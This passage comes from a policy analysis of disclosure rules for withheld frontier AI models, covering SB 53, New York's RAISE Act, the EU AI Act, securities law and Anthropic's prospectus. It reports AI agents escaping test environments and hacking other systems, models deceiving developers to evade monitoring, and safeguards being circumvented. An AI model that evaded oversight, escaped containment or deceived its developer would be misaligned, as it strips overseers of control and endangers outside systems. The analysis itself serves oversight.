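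A duty can also reduce what companies publish voluntarily. In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, sellers below 20 stay silent. Suppose the law now requires every seller to state, at no cost, whether its quality is above or below 50. Sellers below 20 still don't disclose their exact quality. But buyers now know that a seller who reports being above 50 and discloses nothing more is worth at least 50, so sellers between 50 and 70 no longer pay to prove their exact quality. The share of sellers who give no exact figure rises from 20% to 40%.

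If a law required AI developers to report only whether a model had crossed a threshold, some developers that now publish detailed scores might decide that reporting "below the threshold" was enough.

*Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) describes mixed evidence from companies. Some studies find that companies disclose more when other public information gets worse, while others find that the two rise together. Their model suggests that the difference depends on why companies stay silent. Required reports tend to replace voluntary ones when disclosure is cheap and managers almost certainly have the information. Their example is environmental and social reports, which 78% of S&P 500 companies published voluntarily.

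Required reports tend to encourage voluntary ones when investors have good information of their own and disclosure is expensive, or when investors doubt that managers have anything to report. For example, a strong company may stay silent because investors' private research keeps its share price high. If better public information from required reports leads investors to trade less on that research, the company has more reason to speak. Withheld AI models often involve secrets that are expensive to disclose and doubt about what the developer has tested, so they seem closer to the cases where required reports encourage voluntary ones. But Banerjee and colleagues assume that managers care about the share price, which is only one of an AI developer's concerns.

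### Four ways to design the duty

Lawmakers could require developers to publish their results, report them privately to an authority, admit an outside auditor, or state why they are withholding a model.

| Design | Who could tell weakness from danger | What competitors would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Anyone who reads the results | How strong the model is, and perhaps how it works |
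| Confidential reporting | The authority | Little, unless the report leaks |
| Third-party audit | The auditor, and the public if the verdict is specific | Whatever the verdict reveals |
| Stated reason | The public, if someone checks the reason | That the model is probably strong, if the reason is danger |

Public reporting would help outsiders most. In the earlier example where cost and secrecy also led developers to withhold some safe models, 30 of the 48 withheld models were weak and 12 were both strong and hazardous. With a single reliable score for general ability, outsiders could rule out the weak models, and the probability that a withheld model was hazardous would rise from 25% for all 48 to 67% for the remaining 18. Hazard results would remove most of the remaining doubt about which of those 18 were hazardous.

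But public reporting could also speed up the race. In Ding's example, advanced laboratories often keep quiet, so the rival speeds up after only 61% of voluntary warnings. If every laboratory with evidence of a hazard had to publish it, 70% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up every time. By Ding's figures, the chance of an accident would rise from 3.6% with no warnings to 3.8%.

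Confidential reporting does better in the same example. If every laboratory with evidence had to report it privately, and the rival learned nothing, the chance of an accident would be 3.2%, compared with about 3.44% when laboratories could choose between public reports, private reports and silence. The 3.2% figure applies only if the duty doesn't reduce testing. If more than about 60% of laboratories stopped testing because of the duty, the voluntary system would be safer. But a duty to report privately is probably less likely to discourage testing, because customers and investors wouldn't see a bad result.

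The public still couldn't tell whether a model was withheld because it was weak or because it was dangerous unless the authority spoke or acted. *Free the Information* argues that many US agencies may publish even genuine trade secrets when this serves the public interest, and proposes that they do so in a controlled way. An agency could then announce that a model was hazardous without releasing the evidence. But developers couldn't be sure that their reports would stay secret. Ding also suggests that an overseer hold confidential logs of required evaluations, which would show how laboratories' published warnings differ from the findings they withhold.

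An outside auditor could examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion. That conclusion would help outsiders only if it distinguished a weak model from a hazardous one. "The developer followed its policy" could apply to either. Competitors would learn much of the same information from a finding of hazard as from a public warning, although the auditor could leave out the scores and methods.

Auditors lack a government's powers, so they may not discover a test that the developer hasn't mentioned. They may also have too little competition, since few organizations can test a frontier model. According to *Test Design*, a certifier with a monopoly sets a higher standard than sellers would choose, but reduces the amount of testing to increase its revenue.

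A duty to give a reason would be the least burdensome of the four and would expose few technical secrets, but a developer with a weak model would often rather call it dangerous than admit it is weak. Suppose that, among the 48 withheld models, all 12 hazardous ones and half of the 30 weak ones came with a claim of danger. The probability that such a claim was true would be 44%, compared with a 25% probability of hazard for a withheld model with no stated reason. If checks and penalties reduced the false claims from 15 to 3, the probability would rise to 80%. If developers claimed danger for all 48, it would be 25%, and the claim would provide no information.

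The rule would also have to prevent vague answers, such as "commercial reasons", and selective ones like those drug companies give after a refusal. Lawmakers could require the developer to list every important reason publicly and confidentially send the supporting evidence to an authority or auditor. Outsiders would then learn why the developer was withholding the model, and competitors would learn much less than from a full set of results.

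None of these designs would help much if the duty began only when a developer released a model. A developer could then avoid reporting by keeping the model for its own use. This would give it another reason to withhold strong, safe models, which would make withholding even harder to interpret.

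## What current rules require when a model is held back

None of the main disclosure laws for frontier models requires a developer to tell the public why it is withholding a model. The duty to publish information mostly begins when someone outside the company can use the model. California also requires reports about models kept inside the company, but developers send those to state officials confidentially.

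### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a safety framework even if it has released nothing. The developer must explain in the framework how it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively within the company, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal use. Outsiders learn the company's rules from the framework, but not whether a particular model exists or how it performed in testing.

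A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, alter or copy it, or build it into other software. A system card can serve as this report. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Project Glasswing probably would count, since the partners used Mythos Preview to secure their own software. A developer that refuses to sell a model to the public may therefore still have to publish a report on it, but not if only its staff and evaluators use the model.

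A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials who need the information may see them. The law expressly permits the state to pass incident reports and employees' warnings on to the legislature or the federal government, but it does not expressly permit this for the internal-use summaries. An annual public report, due from January 2027, will cover only incidents. State officials could therefore know that a withheld model was dangerous when the public did not.

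Even that official may not learn much. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It counts cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that mainly helped human hackers might fall outside the definition, although such help was a large part of the worry about Mythos Preview. The summaries also aren't meant to cover quality. If a delayed model doesn't appear in them, the official can't tell whether it is weak, safe or not yet assessed.

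SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers exaggerating the risk as well as downplaying it, so a company that knowingly called a harmless model catastrophic would break the law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is very little for a company that hopes to attract billions in investment, though it might worry more about having to show a court its test results. A vague statement such as "the model isn't ready" would probably escape the ban, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

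Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, including incidents during internal use. Most kinds of incident qualify only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify.

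The law protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect them for talking to journalists, who have been the public's main source on unreleased models.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final amendments on March 27, 2026. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law.

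New York's computing threshold is the same as California's. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. When Governor Hochul signed the original bill, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that doing any of these partly in the state is enough. The act could therefore cover a model that nobody outside the company can use, if staff in New York help to build or run it. Even then, the developer may not have to publish anything about the model. The amendments follow California's law, so public reports on individual models will probably still not be due until deployment.

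In New York, who enforces the law may matter more than how it is worded. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. It could use them to ask more precise questions about internal models than California does, but whether it will won't be clear until it writes the rules.

Both state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump on December 11, 2025, that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one.

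### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market, which means supplying it there for the first time. Its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer can therefore usually keep a model outside the act by never offering it in Europe.

The act's introductory notes narrow this gap. If a company sells a product with its model built in, the model counts as being on the market even if customers can't use it separately. Purely internal use doesn't count unless it is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. A model that writes a developer's code and generates training data is a hard case because the developer's next product may depend on it.

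A provider may have to notify the European Commission about a model while still training it. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model long before its launch. But a developer with no plan to offer the model in Europe can argue that it isn't a "provider" of that model.

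A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how to comply. By the time a company puts a model with systemic risk on the market, it should give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, its evaluations and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A model that never reaches the market needs no such report, though the code also calls for some testing during development.

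The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

How far these powers extend to unreleased models may soon become clearer. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The report came after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the law. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover testing in "real-world conditions", but it is unclear whether that includes an agent that accidentally gets out of a laboratory.

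### When duties begin at release

| Duty | What triggers it | Who gets the information | Does a purely internal model escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | Being a large frontier developer | The public | Partly, because it covers policies and not individual models |
| California transparency report | Giving outsiders a model to use | The public | Yes |
| California internal-use summary | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | State emergency office | No |
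| New York's public reports, from 2027 | Probably deployment | The public | Probably |
| EU notice | Reaching the computing threshold | The Commission | Probably, if no European release is planned |
| EU model report, under the code | Placing the model on the European market | The AI Office | Yes |

Developers don't have to file most of these reports for a purely internal model, so they may withhold some models just to avoid reporting. The effect on an outsider's inference depends on which models they withhold. In the earlier example, a withheld strong model had a 67% chance of being hazardous (12 out of 18). Suppose a duty to report at release leads developers to withhold four more strong models. If all four are safe models whose reports might have helped competitors, the chance falls to 55% (12 out of 22). If all four are hazardous models whose reports would have looked bad, it rises to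 73% (16 out of 22), but the public loses reports on the models it most needs to know about.

The effect is probably small for a model that would sell well. The policy analyst Dean Ball points out that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). Few companies would give up that revenue to avoid publishing a summary of their risk assessments, especially since most large developers already publish system cards. The incentive matters more for a model with little commercial value, such as an exploratory version slightly better than the one on sale. Even a modest reporting burden could be enough reason not to release it.

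Rules tied to a model's release can also miss a large model that a company uses only to train the smaller models it sells. The company would report on the smaller models, but perhaps not on the more capable one used to train them.

### What Anthropic must tell investors

Anthropic has had further disclosure duties since its shares began trading on Nasdaq, which Euronews reported in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

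US securities law doesn't require a listed company to publish everything its investors want to know. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that silence isn't misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), it confirmed that the main rule against misleading statements lets investors sue over half-truths but not pure silence. A company selling new shares faces stricter liability for what its registration statement leaves out. Afterward, it must file regular reports and announce certain events within days, but withholding an AI model isn't one of those events.

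Whether an unreleased model matters legally depends on whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For something that may or may not happen, *Basic* weighs how likely it is against how much it would change the company. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 30% chance of releasing a model that would add 10% to its value. The expected gain is $30 billion, which is probably material. An exploratory model with a 5% chance of adding 1% is worth an expected $500 million, only 0.05% of the company, and probably isn't. (Courts don't apply the sum mechanically, and a small gain could still matter if the company had told investors to expect it.)

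By this standard, Model 2's commercial value alone probably didn't make it material. A flagship model that missed its launch date probably would be material, and investors' reactions to the delays at Meta and Anthropic suggest that they care about such delays. A model's danger can also make it material, because an accident or a government order could cost the company far more than one missed launch. But materiality alone doesn't require the company to announce a model. The company can stay silent until something else requires disclosure, although insiders who know about the model generally can't trade on that knowledge.

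The rule against half-truths is the most useful of these for interpreting a delay. If a listed company tells investors that a model is late because of safety work when the main reason is poor test scores, shareholders who lose money may be able to sue. SB 53 wouldn't help them if the statement didn't concern catastrophic risk. Securities law covers false claims about strength as well as danger, and damages could far exceed $1 million. The risk of such suits makes a listed developer's explanation somewhat more credible than a private one's, though companies can still decline to comment on unreleased models. Antifraud rules also apply to sales of private shares, but private companies usually make far fewer testable public statements.

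### What the prospectus warned about

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26, contains an unusual number of warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Some of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 concern models that the public may never use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that misaligned behavior in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". Such behavior could also introduce flaws into the training of future models. The company also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. An investor who read this would know that withholding a model doesn't remove the risk to the company.

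Legal liability only partly justifies believing these warnings more than Anthropic's earlier ones. The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that the company risked little by discussing existential risk until it had to describe the danger under legal liability. A company that leaves out a serious risk may have to pay damages, but investors seldom sue because a company warned them too much, so lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. The most informative passages report what has already happened. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes one, in which the company admits that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

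Anthropic's IPO filing describes who can delay a release more clearly than when they would do so. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to ask whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Ordinary shareholders can't easily take it away, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

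Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This status gives directors legal cover to withhold a profitable model but doesn't specify when they should. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts said the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

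Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would allow outside evaluators but wouldn't slow frontier development on its own. About a month later, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A delay that short is consistent with a policy against long unilateral slowdowns, but it shows that investors can't rely on the policy to rule out a pause.

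Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. If so, a strong model could be very valuable to Anthropic even if it is never sold. Investors who assume that every withheld model is lost revenue would then undervalue some of these models.

The filing left out results for the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth had slowed, and some critics accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz replied that the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier and that he expected the results in the next amendment. Investors could settle the dispute by waiting, because listed companies have deadlines for their accounts, but no securities rule sets a deadline for publishing an AI model's test results.

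### When the government decides

Developers decided whether to withhold a model until June 2026, when the US government began to take part. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice.

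Anthropic didn't choose the June withdrawal. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. An outsider might still have mistaken the withdrawal for caution. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary written during the withdrawal, points out that a government suspension is hard to tell from a voluntary pause because the models become unavailable either way. It suggests looking at the timing, since a developer pausing on its own judgment would normally hold back its next model instead of withdrawing one it had already released.

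That test works less well if the government requests a delay and nobody announces the request. Suppose developers delay 30 strong models: 12 because they judge them hazardous, 8 because of cost or secrecy, and 10 because the government asked. If every request is public, an outsider can exclude those 10, so the chance that any other delay reflects the developer's own fear of harm is 12 in 20, or 60%. If the requests are secret, the outsider can't exclude them, and the chance for any delay is 12 in 30, or 40%.

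A government request may be evidence of danger, because officials can have intelligence that the developer lacks and might compare tests of several companies' models. But governments also have motives that have little to do with a model's abilities. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War over military uses of its models, and Fortune reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth "took a victory lap" after the June order. Nolan reports that a federal court later found the government's actions in that dispute retaliatory, while an appeals panel upheld the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. These rulings concerned a different measure, so they don't show why the Commerce Department acted, but they show that an outsider can't assume an official restriction is a technical finding.

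Secrecy also makes false excuses easier. A company with a disappointing model could hint that officials had asked it to wait, and officials who never discuss their requests wouldn't contradict it. If a secret request did delay an important product, a listed company couldn't legally mislead investors about the reason, but it might be able to give none.

In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government was still withholding details of the framework. Publishing how long reviews usually take would help outsiders interpret a delay without revealing anything about a particular model. If most reviews took the full 30 days, a month's delay would be little evidence of hazard, but a three-month delay would need another explanation.

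A developer has a reason to reveal a government request because it doesn't want to look weak. It may still keep quiet to preserve good relations with the government or avoid alarming customers. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. Making a government request public doesn't help a company do either of these things.

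### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the government a permanent role by requiring developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over information on request. Developers could not deploy a system until they complied. The bill defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that the developer held back, but the government might still be able to demand information about it.

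Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. The wording matters because California's requirement for confidential summaries is the clearest American duty to report on models that never leave the company. If a federal law replaced it with duties that apply at release, officials would know less than they do now.

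Any bill that this Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Arguments over wider duties

The main argument for wider duties is that internal models can do harm. AI Frontiers argues that these models are the first to develop dangerous abilities and the most attractive to foreign spies, who gain more from stealing a new model than from waiting for its release. It also argues that companies spend too little on security, because part of the benefit goes to their competitors. It compares AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must follow safety rules even though they sell nothing to the public. It proposes that the government require companies to provide more information about their most capable internal systems, including how they use and protect them.

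The largest developers already write long risk reports, so the extra work is a weak objection in their case. The objection is stronger if the duty covers every training run, because Anthropic, for example, would have to write a full report on each of its many exploratory models that nobody uses. A duty triggered by extensive internal use would cover Model 2 but leave out most abandoned experiments and many failed models, so it would do more to reveal danger than weakness.

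Security is a harder problem, because a government office that collects accounts of every developer's most dangerous models and weakest safeguards would be an obvious target for spies. California tries to limit the damage from theft by asking for summaries and restricting who may read them, but this also gives officials less evidence with which to challenge a developer's conclusions. Inspectors could instead examine the full evidence at the company and take away only their findings, though this would need more expert staff than a state emergency office is likely to have.

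Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep early reports confidential, but a weaker reason to keep them from the government altogether, and it matters less as the model ages. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets from their public documents if they keep the full text for five years and describe, as far as they safely can, what they removed and why. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to withheld models and set a date for publishing the reason a model was withheld, late enough that most of what competitors could learn from it would be out of date.
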